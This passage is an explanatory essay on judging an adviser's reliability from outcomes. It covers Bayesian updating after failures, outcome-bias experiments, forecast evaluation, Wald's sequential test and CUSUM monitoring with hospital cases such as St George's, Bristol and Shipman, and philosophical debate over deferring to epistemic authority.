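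In general, if an adviser claims a success rate of *a* and the rival figure is *b*, then

a failure multiplies the odds on the adviser's figure by (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*), and a success multiplies them by *a* / *b*.

If the rival figure is 50%, a success multiplies the odds in favor of the doctor's 90% by only 1.8, so it takes about three successes to offset one failure. The next table shows how this changes with the rival figure, starting each time from 95% confidence in the doctor's 90%.

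| Rival figure | A failure divides the odds by | Confidence after one failure | Successes needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 90% | 6 |
| 50% | 5 | 79% | 3 |
| 20% | 8 | 70% | 2 |
| 0% | 10 | 66% | 1 |

One failure barely matters if the rival figure is 80%, because failures are fairly common at either rate. If you started out 95% confident in the doctor's figure, the doctor is still more likely than not to be right, even if the only other possibility is that the treatment never works. The doctor gave failure a 10% chance, and no rival can give it more than 100%, so one failure can divide the odds in the doctor's favor by at most ten. A failure can lower your confidence more when the adviser's claim is bolder. If the doctor had said 99%, one failure would cut your confidence from 95% to 28% against a rival figure of 50%.

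A failure lowers your confidence more than a success raises it, but failures should also be rarer. In the 50% case, there is an 88% chance of a success, which would raise your confidence to 97%, and a 12% chance of a failure, which would lower it to 79%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is the 95% you started with. Someone who reacts to failures but takes successes for granted will therefore gradually lose trust in a good doctor. If ten patients take the treatment and nine recover, those results should raise your confidence from 95% to 99.9%. If you heard only about the patient who didn't recover, and treated that as all the evidence, your confidence would fall to 79%.

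Doubting the doctor's figure also isn't enough reason to choose another treatment. Averaged over both possible rates, the chance that the treatment works for the next patient is 88% at the start, 82% after one failure and 67% after two. By then you think the doctor's figure is probably wrong, but the treatment is still a better choice than one that works 60% of the time.

All this assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. That assumption is often reasonable for different patients, but less so for one patient who takes the same drug twice. Suppose an antibiotic fails only when the bacteria are resistant to it. If your first course failed, the second will fail too, whether the drug works for 90% of patients or for 50%. The second failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no further evidence against the doctor's figure. The first failure was a good reason to try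 another drug, but a much weaker reason to leave your doctor, unless they insisted on prescribing the same one again.

### The drug, the diagnosis and the doctor

When a doctor prescribes a drug, the advice depends on at least two claims: that you have a certain illness, and that the drug usually cures it. The diagnosis may be wrong even if the drug's success rate is well established. Suppose the diagnosis was 95% likely to be right, the drug works for 90% of people who have the illness, and 20% of misdiagnosed people get better anyway.

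Out of 1,000 patients who receive this diagnosis, 950 have the illness, and the drug fails for 95 of them. The other 50 don't have it, and 40 of them fail to recover. In total, 135 patients don't recover, and 40 of them were misdiagnosed. If you are one of the 135, the chance that your diagnosis was wrong has risen from 5% to about 30%.

This is a good reason to re-examine the case. But the result depends heavily on the starting figures. If the diagnosis had been only 80% likely, a failure would raise the chance of misdiagnosis from 20% to 67%, and the doctor should probably look for another explanation before trying a second course. If the illness often cleared up by itself, so that 80% of misdiagnosed patients recovered anyway, a failure would raise the chance of misdiagnosis only from 5% to about 10%. Recovery would be weak evidence too, since nearly everyone would recover whether or not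 the diagnosis was right.

The failure is much weaker evidence about the doctor. Suppose you are 90% sure that you have a good doctor, whose diagnoses in cases like yours are right 95% of the time, rather than a worse one, whose diagnoses are right 80% of the time. The good doctor's patients fail to recover 13.5% of the time and the worse doctor's 24% of the time, so one failure lowers your confidence in your doctor from 90% to 84%. If a re-examination then shows that the diagnosis was wrong, your confidence falls to 69%. If it confirms the diagnosis, your confidence rises to 91%, slightly above where it began.

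The doctor's response may be better evidence than the failure. Suppose nine in ten good doctors would reconsider the diagnosis at this point, but only half of the worse ones would. A refusal would then divide the odds that your doctor is good by five, and your confidence would drop from 84% to about 50%.

### Judging decisions by how they turn out

People find it hard to separate a bad result from a bad decision. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments on this tendency. Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result when the result adds no information about the decision's quality. The experimenters gave people everything the decision-maker knew, including the odds, and varied only the result.

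In the first experiment, 20 students rated the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) through 0 (the decision and its opposite are equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, even though the stated risk of death was the same in both cases.

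The gap was smaller when the patient made the choice himself, with ratings of 1.00 after success and 0.75 after death. Across all matched pairs, the students rated the success higher 44% of the time and the failure higher 9% of the time. They gave equal ratings 46% of the time, partly because many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

The experimenters asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored it, but all four had rated the successes higher.

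Twenty students are a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern when it repeated the bypass case online with 692 people. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. They rated the physician's choice 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, and the patient's choice 1.76 after success and 0.90 after failure. Nobody rated the decision without knowing the result, so the study can't show how much of the gap came from praise for success and how much from blame for failure. It also tested only one medical case.

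Most of these participants, unlike the students in 1988, thought that the outcome should count. Only 44 said that it definitely or probably should not, and even they rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96). Most people may accept judging by results as a principle, which would make it harder to correct than an unintended error.

Outcomes can also change whom people are willing to rely on. In their last experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in a class on decision-making whether they would let another student choose gambles for both of them. They measured willingness by the price at which each student would agree, from receiving $5 to paying $5. The students then read about two choices the other student had made between decks of cards, where a red card won $20 for each of them. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other had an unknown mixture.

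Of the 56 students who read that the other person had won both times, 18 became more willing to hand over the decision and one became less willing. Of the 55 who read about two losses, five became more willing and 20 became less willing. Most of the class, 67 students, didn't change their answer.

The mistake is especially clear in the version where the other student drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. If you know nothing about the mystery deck and draw a red card, the formula for short records gives a two-thirds chance of another red, so it is better to stay. After a black card, the chance of red is one third, so it is better to switch. Switching was therefore the right choice if the student lost the first draw and a mistake if the student won it. Yet 12 of the 29 readers who learned of the losses became less willing to rely on the student, while 13 of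 the 29 who learned of the wins became more willing.

People even let results that never happened affect their ratings. In another of the experiments, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. When he took the $200, participants rated his decision 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, on a scale from −30 to 30. If people judge advice the same way, they will think worse of good advice they rejected whenever ignoring it happens to turn out well.

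Medical training doesn't remove outcome bias, though senior doctors seem to show less of it. Liaw, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making*, tested 181 doctors and medical students in the United States. One question described a friend who turns down a certain $10 to bet on a coin toss that pays $15 or nothing. The bet is poor because it pays $7.50 on average, but participants rated the decision more highly when the friend won. Over six such questions, 86 participants showed outcome bias, 86 showed none and nine leaned the other way. The average bias was 1.8 points for students and 0.6 for attending physicians, the most senior group, out of a maximum of 12. Liaw and colleagues suggest that doctors may learn to separate luck from judgement over their careers, but also that senior doctors may be more confident and so less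 ready to change their first opinion of a decision.

### When an outcome is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey accept outcomes as legitimate evidence about a decision in two situations. The first is when the decision-maker knew things you don't, because the result can help you infer what they knew. If you know only that a decision ended in disaster, you can reasonably suspect that someone decided badly, which is why people set up inquiries after space-shuttle accidents. The inference is especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to lie about what they knew.

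Suppose a careful physician recommends surgery only to patients with about an 8% risk of dying, while a reckless one also recommends it to frail patients, so 40% of those who have it die. If all you know is that a patient died, the odds that the physician is careful fall by a factor of five. If you have seen the records and know that this patient's risk was 8%, you learn nothing more about the physician from the death. The students in the bypass experiment knew the risk, so their reaction counts as a bias, but most real patients and families are closer to knowing only the outcome.

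Outcomes can also help you learn the odds in a series of similar decisions. A black card drawn from a deck of unknown composition is evidence about what the deck contains, but one drawn from an ordinary deck isn't, because you already know what's in it. Likewise, a failed treatment is a reason to lower your estimate of its success rate only if you didn't already know the rate was 90%.

The two psychologists later criticised other researchers for treating judgement by outcomes as a bias without showing that it was one. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that this criticism rested on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of inferring a cause because its usual effect has appeared. He added that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias. The charge doesn't apply to someone who uses likelihood ratios,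 because inferring a bad decision from a bad outcome is sound if you allow for how often good decisions end badly and how common bad decisions are.

You can learn more about a doctor from how a treatment failed than from the fact that it failed. Suppose it failed because you were allergic to the drug, and the allergy was in your medical notes. The doctor can't attribute this to the bad luck expected in 10% of cases. If a careful doctor would make such a mistake with one patient in 1,000 and a careless one with one in 50, the mistake divides the odds that your doctor is careful by 20, and 95% confidence falls to 49%. Baron and Hershey recommend reviewing decisions that end badly from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. Here, that would mean finding out whether the doctor had read the notes. Some successes are worth reviewing too, because a careless doctor's patients often recover.

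### Forecasts on the wrong side of 50%

People make a similar mistake with forecasts when they treat any probability above 50% as a yes and any below it as a no. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner call this the "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy" in their book *Superforecasting*. After Donald Trump won the 2016 US presidential election, many people concluded that the forecasters had failed, because most had given Hillary Clinton a 70% to 95% chance of winning. Gardner replied in *Forecasting the Trumpocalypse* that nobody could be sure the forecasts were wrong, since events with a 10% or 20% chance do happen. He recalls that former US Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin almost had to pound the table to make even sophisticated policymakers understand that something with an 80% chance of happening still had a 20% chance of not happening.

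Tetlock said much the same of Nate Silver, whose final forecast gave Clinton about a 70% chance of winning. The miss didn't make Silver a bad forecaster, he said in a Knowledge at Wharton article: "It just means he's not perfect." It may not show even that, since calibrated forecasts of 70% miss three times in ten.

The election was still evidence about the forecasters, but sorting them by which candidate they thought more likely to win ignores most of that evidence. Those who gave Clinton a 70% chance gave Trump 30%, while those who gave her 95% gave him only 5%. His victory therefore favoured the first group over the second by six to one, although both had thought Clinton more likely to win. The result hardly distinguished between a forecaster who gave Trump 51% and one who gave him 49%, even though only the first would have looked right.

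Good forecasters favour the wrong outcome fairly often. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe four years of tournaments, which their team of volunteers won every year. The team's combined forecasts gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% in 86% of cases. Someone who judged the team by one random forecast would have had about a one in seven chance of dismissing it.

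Experiments suggest that people react more to whether advice paid off than to how accurate the stated probability was. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) asked people to imagine that a financial adviser had told them how likely a stock was to rise. Participants then read that acting on the forecast had made or lost them money, and rated the adviser's accuracy, credit or blame, and future trustworthiness. Among 601 people in the second experiment, advisers whose forecasts came true scored 5.5 on a combined measure of credibility, against 2.6 for the others. The forecast's numerical error seemed to matter at first, but it made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for how clearly the forecast implied a recommendation and whether that recommendation had paid off.

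Some of this reaction was reasonable, because the participants knew nothing else about the adviser. If someone of unknown skill gives a stock a 75% chance of rising and it falls, the fall halves the odds that the true chance was 75% rather than 50%. But the adviser's wording also affected participants' opinions. Compared with an adviser who gave a rise "about a 25% chance", they thought less of one who called it "unlikely" if the stock rose, and more of that adviser if it didn't. Collins and Mandel's explanation is that "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, while a low number leaves the recommendation unclear. They propose that experts separate forecasts from advice, giving forecasts as numbers and supporting advice with arguments.

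Advisers who expect to be judged by single outcomes have a reason to avoid giving numbers. In Hidden Brain's *Guessing Games*, Tetlock points out that a pundit who sees a "distinct possibility" of an invasion can claim to have been right whatever happens, because people take the phrase to mean anything from about 20% to about 80%. A forecaster who says 70% is much more likely to be embarrassed, and so is a doctor who gives a number. A patient who leaves a doctor because a 90% treatment failed may go to one who says only that there is "a good chance" it will help, and then have no figure to check against the results.

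## Telling a run of bad luck from a bad adviser

If you judge an adviser's failures one at a time, you can excuse all of them, because even a good adviser fails like that one time in ten. To notice that an adviser has become unreliable, you have to count the failures and compare the total with the number you would expect from a good adviser.

An adviser with a true success rate of 90% has a 65% chance of at least one failure in ten cases and a 7% chance of three or more. If the rate has dropped to 80%, the chance of three or more failures rises only to 32%. If you dismissed every adviser who failed three or more times in ten cases, you would lose 7% of the good advisers and keep 68% of the worse ones.

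This rule also produces more false alarms the longer you use it. Even if an adviser is right 90% of the time throughout, a hundred cases split into ten batches of ten have a 52% chance of including at least one batch with three or more failures. Formal statistical tests have the same problem. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes McPherson's calculation for medical trials. Testing the accumulating results ten times, with a 5% risk of a false positive each time, raises the overall risk to nearly 20%. McPherson recommended using a stricter threshold for each test (about 1% instead of 5%) and fixing the number and timing of the tests before the trial began.

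### Wald's sequential test

Ideally, you could check an adviser's record after every case without false alarms accumulating. The statistician Abraham Wald found a way to do this during the Second World War, when manufacturers needed to check the quality of armaments. He called it the sequential probability ratio test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

You first choose two success rates to tell apart, such as 90% and 80%, and then keep a running score. The score starts at zero and changes after each case by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A failure is twice as probable at 80% as at 90%, so it adds ln(0.2 / 0.1), or 0.693. A success adds ln(0.8 / 0.9), or −0.118. This updates the odds as in the last section, except that logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. It still takes about six successes to offset one failure.

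Next you choose how often you are willing to be wrong. Let α be the false alarm rate, the chance of raising an alarm about an adviser who is still right 90% of the time. Let β be the miss rate, the chance of accepting one who is right only 80% of the time. The score then has two limits:

upper limit = ln((1 − β) / α), lower limit = ln(β / (1 − α)).

With a 5% false alarm rate and a 20% miss rate, the limits are 2.77 and −1.56. You raise the alarm if the score reaches the upper limit, accept the 90% figure if it reaches the lower one, and otherwise wait for the next case. Four straight failures are enough to raise the alarm, and fourteen straight successes to accept the 90% figure. Most records are more mixed, and for those you can convert the limits into a count of failures.

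| Cases so far | Accept the 90% | Keep counting | Raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Not yet possible | 0 to 4 failures | 5 or more |
| 20 | 0 failures | 1 to 6 | 7 or more |
| 40 | Up to 3 | 4 to 9 | 10 or more |
| 80 | Up to 9 | 10 to 15 | 16 or more |

Three failures in ten cases are therefore a reason to keep counting. On average the test takes about 40 cases to reach a decision, whichever of the two rates is true. If you fixed the number of cases in advance, you would need 70 to 80 for the same error rates. In 1948, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer cases on average.

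An adviser who sets off the alarm may still be more likely to be unlucky than bad. A score of 2.77 means that the record is 16 times as probable at 80% as at 90%. If you began 95% sure of the 90% figure, your odds were 19 to 1, and dividing them by 16 leaves you 54% sure, which is good reason to investigate.

### Charts that run indefinitely

Wald's test ends when it reaches a decision, but an adviser who passes today may get worse next year. If you kept adding to the score, earlier successes would hide a later decline. After 50 straight successes the score would be −5.9, and it would then take 13 failures in a row to reach the alarm limit.

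The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + points for this case).

The chart has no lower limit, so monitoring never ends with a finding that the adviser is good. Four failures in a row will set off the alarm, however many successes came before them.

A chart that runs for ever is certain to give a false alarm eventually, but you can control how long that usually takes. With the points and the alarm limit above, an adviser who stays at 90% sets off a false alarm after somewhat more than 400 cases on average, while one who has dropped to 80% sets off a real one after just under 50. A higher limit would make both waits longer. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011) point out in *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts* that the average is also a little misleading. A few very long waits pull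 it up, so more than half of false alarms come sooner than average.

Surgeons who take harder cases lose more patients, so a fair chart has to allow for each patient's risk. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, adapted the CUSUM to do this. If a patient's expected risk of death is *p*, and you want to know whether the odds of death have doubled, then

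a death adds ln(2 / (1 + *p*)), and a survival subtracts ln(1 + *p*).

For a patient with a 3% risk of death, a death adds 0.66 to the surgeon's score and a survival subtracts 0.03. For a patient with a 20% risk, a death adds 0.51 and a survival subtracts 0.18. Two deaths among ten low-risk patients therefore raise the score by 1.09, while two deaths among ten high-risk patients lower it by 0.44. Most of the difference comes from the survivals, which subtract more when the patients are high-risk.

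Risk-adjusted tests have done well on real records. Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, applied a version of Wald's test to 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts, looking for hospitals where the odds of death had doubled. The state had identified five cases of high mortality, counting each year at each hospital separately. The test found all five and raised one false alarm. It could also have been much faster, since one hospital's first bad year became public at least two years after the state had collected the data. But the researchers ran the test on old, carefully checked records, and they expect it to do less well on live ones.

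### Heart transplants at St George's

In September 2000, St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants over concern that more patients were dying than before. Newspapers reported that 80% of the last ten patients had died, more than five times the national average. Few people would think such a figure needed a statistical test.

Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, reviewed the whole programme. Since 1986 the hospital had carried out 371 transplants, and 79 patients had died within 30 days, a rate of 21%. The researchers couldn't get a national average for the whole period, so they used 15% as a benchmark. They counted five deaths among the last ten patients, not the eight that newspapers had reported, and presume that the newspapers used a different survival period or ordered the operations differently. Eight deaths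 in ten transplants had happened only once, in 1994, during the programme's only run of five deaths in a row.

They then applied seven tests to the record, both at the end of the series and after each operation along the way.

| Test | What it looks for | Result at the end | First alarm | False alarm rate over the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mortality | A rate different from 15% | Alarm | Operation 16 (1988) | 17% |
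| Excess mortality | A rate above 20% | No alarm | Operation 19 (1988) | 28% |
| Moving average | Eight deaths in ten operations | No alarm | Operation 230 (1994) | 0.2% |
| Run of deaths | Five deaths in a row | No alarm | Operation 230 (1994) | 2.3% |
| Wald's test | 20% rather than 15% | Alarm | Operation 56 (1990) | 5% |
| CUSUM | A rate above 15% | Alarm | Operation 57 (1990) | 11% |
| CRAM chart | A change from the unit's own past | No alarm | Operation 104 (1991), for a fall in deaths | 25% |

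All seven tests gave an alarm at some point, but only three did at the end of the series, partly because the tests were designed to detect different things. Those three compare the record with the 15% benchmark, and there is good evidence that mortality was high by that standard. The benchmark may even have been lenient, because the national rate from 1995 to 1999 was about 12%. The patients' risk factors don't explain the excess. Among the later patients, whose risk factors the hospital had recorded, about twice as many died as those factors predicted.

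The public worry, though, was that a satisfactory programme had recently become a bad one, and the evidence for this is weak. The CRAM (cumulative risk adjusted mortality) chart compares a unit with its own past, and the only change it showed was an improvement early in the programme. One of 23 patients died in 1998 and four of eight in 2000, but eight operations are very few. Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns (1998), in *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, had calculated that about 160 operations are needed for a 90% chance of detecting a rise in mortality from 10% to 20%. At the pace of 1998 and 1999, the programme would have taken nearly seven years to do that many transplants.

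False alarm rates alone aren't enough to decide which test to believe. The moving average has a rate of only 0.2% because eight deaths in ten operations would hardly ever happen by chance. But it would also miss most real declines. Even if mortality had doubled from 15% to 30%, only about one in 600 batches of ten operations would contain eight deaths.

The main lesson from Poloniecki and colleagues is that nobody can calculate a false alarm rate if they decide to test, and choose the test, after seeing the poor results. A false alarm rate is how often a procedure would raise an alarm if nothing had changed. The rates in the table are correct for someone who chose that test in 1986 and kept to it. Someone who notices a cluster of deaths and then tests for that kind of cluster is following a different procedure, because they would have tested for another pattern if the deaths had fallen that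 way. No one can list all the patterns that would have worried them.

Five patients died in the last ten operations. If mortality had been 21% throughout, the chance of five or more deaths in a particular ten operations would be only 4%. But the programme contained 37 separate batches of ten, and the chance that at least one of them would have five or more deaths is 78%. The 4% figure is right only for someone who had decided beforehand to look at those ten patients, so it is wrong for someone who looked because of the deaths.

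Two of the researchers had ties to the hospital, one of them as its medical director, so they had an interest in concluding that bad luck could explain a good deal. But their figures don't rule out a fault in the programme. If the hospital had run Wald's test from the start, it would have had an alarm in 1990, when there was time to investigate calmly.

### Bristol and Shipman

People kept trusting the infant heart surgery service at Bristol Royal Infirmary for years after its record showed poor results. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Final Report* (2001) found that the death rate among babies under one who had open-heart surgery there was roughly double the rate elsewhere in England in five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994. From 1991 to 1995, between 30 and 35 more of these babies died than would have died at a typical centre.

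The doctors collected data on deaths, circulated reports and met to discuss them, and the inquiry described Bristol as "awash with data". But nobody had agreed how many deaths were too many, and nobody outside the hospital was checking. The national advisory group for such services thought the Royal College of Surgeons or the health authorities were doing it, while the college thought the advisory group or the hospital was. The doctors expected their results to improve as they gained experience, and some blamed the high death rate on difficult cases. Both explanations are reasonable for one bad year, but without a limit set in advance, the doctors could give them again after the next.

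The inquiry rejected the explanation that the cases were difficult. The statistician David Spiegelhalter was more guarded in a report for the inquiry, *An initial synthesis of statistical sources* (1999). He could adjust only for age, type of operation and period, and he warned that no analysis can fully separate a hospital's quality from unmeasured differences between its patients. But he thought the usual risk factors were unlikely to explain so large a gap.

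The inquiry thought there was enough information from the late 1980s to raise questions. According to the hospital statistics that Spiegelhalter analysed, about 14% of children died after open-heart surgery at Bristol between 1991 and March 1995, compared with 7% elsewhere. The 62 deaths at Bristol imply about 100 operations a year. If someone had started Wald's test in January 1991, with the same error rates as before, it would have needed roughly 65 operations on average to tell 14% from 7%, so it would typically have detected the higher death rate within a year. This ignores differences in how difficult the cases were, so a fair test might have taken longer.

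Harold Shipman, a family doctor in the north of England, murdered at least 215 of his patients before his arrest in 1998. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, report that a risk-adjusted chart could in theory have detected him at the end of 1985. By then he had killed more than 60 people. In practice, nobody was collecting death rates for individual family doctors.

A national chart would also have flagged many innocent doctors. For the public inquiry into the murders, researchers at Imperial College London ran CUSUM charts on 1,009 family doctors, using deaths from 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors, including Shipman, crossed the alarm limit. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. At the same rate, the 27,000 or so family doctors in England and Wales would have set off about 300 false alarms and very few true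 ones, since hardly any doctors are murderers. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using such charts for screening, with a cautious investigation in several stages after each alarm.

This kind of screening has since worked in practice. Imperial College has run CUSUM charts on 122 diagnoses and procedures in English hospitals since 2007 and alerts a hospital when its death rate looks too high. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, these alerts were critical in starting the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency care.

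### Deciding in advance what would change your mind

You can use the same method for an accountant, a forecaster or a piece of software, as long as you eventually find out whether the advice was right. If you don't write down before the first case what will count as a failure and which cases you will include, you will be tempted to excuse the failures of an adviser you like, or to look for extra failures by one you don't.

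The next step is to choose the two success rates. The upper one is what the adviser claims or has achieved so far. The lower one should be a rate at which you would act differently, and this choice affects how long you will have to wait more than any other choice does. If you would get 60% right on your own, you may not care whether an adviser has slipped from 90% to 80%, because you would follow the advice either way. Telling 90% from 60%, with the same error rates as before, takes only about seven cases on average, and two failures at the start are enough for an alarm.

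The error rates should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. If changing advisers is expensive, you might want a 1% false alarm rate, and if a bad adviser could do serious damage, you might want a 10% miss rate. Using both rates makes the test slower. Telling 90% from 80% would then take about 60 cases on average with a good adviser and 86 with a worse one, and it would take seven straight failures at the start to raise an alarm, instead of four.

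The adviser's past rate may itself have been a matter of luck, so it is worth checking too. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes targets that the English health service set for reducing infections with the bacterium MRSA. The regulator fairly published in advance how far a hospital could miss its target before it counted as failing, but the targets started from a single year's figures. Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases in one year and 23 in the next, and the lower number became its baseline. It then had 40, 41 and 38 cases and missed its target three years running, although these numbers were close to the 37 cases it had before the lucky year.

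If you watch many advisers at once, some will look bad by chance. When the regulator compared changes in infection rates at 168 hospital trusts, 16 fell outside limits that should contain 95% of them. Chance alone would put about eight outside. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend adjusting the limits for the number of comparisons. They estimate that a third to a half of the hospitals that one American rating system singled out as unusually good or bad were false positives.

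You should also decide beforehand how you will respond to an alarm. For a doctor or a hospital, the sensible first step is usually to check the data and how difficult the cases were. If the next mistake could kill someone, it may be right to stop following the advice while you check, and to make clear that you are doing this as a precaution and haven't yet reached a judgment.

But people often start thinking about an adviser's record only after a bad run. The cleanest solution is to set the limits now and start counting from the next case, leaving out the run that made you suspicious. This throws away real evidence, and waiting for more may be dangerous. If you have a complete record, you can instead score it from the first case and use Bayes' rule to combine the result with how much you trusted the adviser at the start. The likelihood ratio for a complete record doesn't depend on when you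 decided to look at it. But the two success rates have to be ones you would have chosen before the bad run, and the early successes have to count as much as the recent failures.

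## Following the adviser, weighing the advice, or paying for a check

Once you have estimated how reliable an adviser is, you can follow the advice and set your own opinion aside, combine the advice with your opinion, or pay to find out whether the advice is right. Philosophers have argued mostly about the first two options. Preemption is the view that an authority's opinion should replace your own reasons, while the total evidence view is that it is one strong reason to weigh with the others.

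### The track-record argument

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea of preemption for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) argues that an authority's belief is a reason that replaces your other reasons instead of being added to them. You are justified in treating someone's belief this way if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. You still have your own reasons, but they stop counting, much as a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing the law against being in a hurry.

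The main argument for preemption comes from track records. Raz imagined someone who is deciding whether to sell some shares and knows only that a financial expert makes the right decision more often. If this person gives the expert's opinion extra weight but sometimes sticks to their own, they do as well as the expert when they follow the advice and worse when they don't. So they can reach the expert's level only by following every time.

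To check the argument with numbers, suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time and you are right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and your errors are independent of the adviser's. A hundred questions would then divide as follows.

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **You right** | 63 | 7 |
| **You wrong** | 27 | 3 |

You disagree on 34 questions, and the adviser is right on 27 of them, or 79%. You get 90 right if you always follow the adviser, and 80 if you keep your own answer in a random half of the disagreements.

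Occasionally going against an adviser can simply add mistakes, even when it feels like a sensible compromise. Lackey (2017), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes experiments that Zagzebski cites, in which people and rats predict whether a red or a green light will flash. If the light is green 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time.

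Lackey, a critic of preemption, thinks a better policy than always following the authority is to follow unless you are certain the authority is wrong. This can work. Your 70% might be an average of 95% on 20 questions where you have special knowledge and about 64% on the other 80. If you decided the 20 yourself and followed the adviser on the rest, you would get 91 right instead of 90.

But you would have to recognise those 20 questions, and feeling certain may not be enough. When you and the adviser disagree, the adviser is right nearly four times as often as you are. Trusting your certainty would therefore improve your accuracy only if, in those disagreements, you were at least about four times as likely to feel certain when you were right as when you were wrong.

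Defenders of preemption can reply that the adviser was never an authority for you on the 20 questions, because you are more reliable on them. Lackey answers that someone who keeps judging whether a person still counts as an authority is already weighing evidence. She seems right, but in practice both views support following the adviser unless you can pick out questions on which you do better.

### What your own opinion adds

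In this example, your opinion never changes which answer you should pick, but it should change how confident you are. When you and the adviser agree, you are both right on 63 of 66 questions, or 95%. When you disagree, the adviser is right 79% of the time. If you were always 90% confident in the adviser's answer, you would be too doubtful when you agree and too sure when you disagree. Your Brier score would be 0.090, compared with 0.084 if you used the 95% and the 79%.

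The same figures follow from odds. The adviser's 90% reliability gives odds of 9 to 1, and your 70% gives 7 to 3. If you agree, you multiply the two and get 21 to 1. If you disagree, you divide and get 27 to 7, which still favours the adviser. Your opinion could reverse the answer only if you were more than 90% reliable, but several less reliable opinions can reverse it together. If you and two friends were each 70% reliable, judged independently of one another and of the adviser, and all disagreed with the adviser, the adviser would be right only 41% of the time.

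The philosopher Katherine Dormandy argues against preemption, the view that an authority's belief should replace your own reasons for a conclusion. According to Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022), she argues that an authority's belief and a second, independent reason together support a conclusion better than the authority's belief alone. How much better depends partly on the number of possible answers. If each question had five possible answers, and you and the authority each chose at random among the wrong ones when wrong, you would seldom make the same mistake, and the answers you agreed on would be right 99% of the time.

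The extra information matters most when you also have the option of doing nothing. Suppose that acting on right advice gains you 3, acting on wrong advice loses you 17, and doing nothing gains or loses nothing. By the threshold rule, you should act only if the advice is at least 85% likely to be right. The adviser's 90% accuracy meets that threshold, and acting on all 100 pieces of advice would gain you 100 in total. But if you act only when you agree, you gain 138, because acting on the 34 pieces you disagree with would lose you 38. Your own opinion is therefore useful even though the adviser is the better judge.

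In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren makes a similar objection to Zagzebski's use of Raz. The shareholder has only two options, since putting off the decision amounts to not selling. Someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. If you suspended judgement in every disagreement, you would hold three false beliefs instead of ten.

You would also give up 27 true beliefs to avoid seven false ones, which makes sense only if a false belief is about four times as bad as a true one is good. If suspending judgement means giving each answer 50%, it would raise your Brier score to 0.114, which is worse than copying the adviser. Believing the adviser's answer with 79% confidence is more accurate. Keren accepts preemption but thinks it needs a different justification, based on the authority's good reasons for the belief.

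### When the adviser has already considered your reasons

The figures of 95% and 79% depend on your errors being independent of the adviser's. Suppose the adviser knows everything you know and has evaluated it better. Your opinion then adds no information, and the adviser is right 90% of the time whether you agree or not. You could still be right 70% of the time, but you would agree on 75 questions instead of 66. If you became more confident because your own reasons supported the adviser's answer, you would be counting those reasons twice.

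A more limited form of preemption rests on roughly this idea. Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority* that when you learn what an authority believes, you typically gain reason to think the authority has evaluated your evidence better than you have. They argue that you should then stop relying on that evidence directly. They call this an undercutting defeater, which gives you reason to stop relying on some evidence without itself showing that the conclusion is false.

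They accept exceptions. Jäger describes their example of an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. If you look up on a clear night at the right time and can't see it, you may trust your eyes, because you now have a method at least as good as the astronomer's. In their view, the question has left the astronomer's domain of authority. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would lose authority in the same way if you did see the comet. This is a fair objection to their description of the case, but it doesn't affect what you should believe about the comet.

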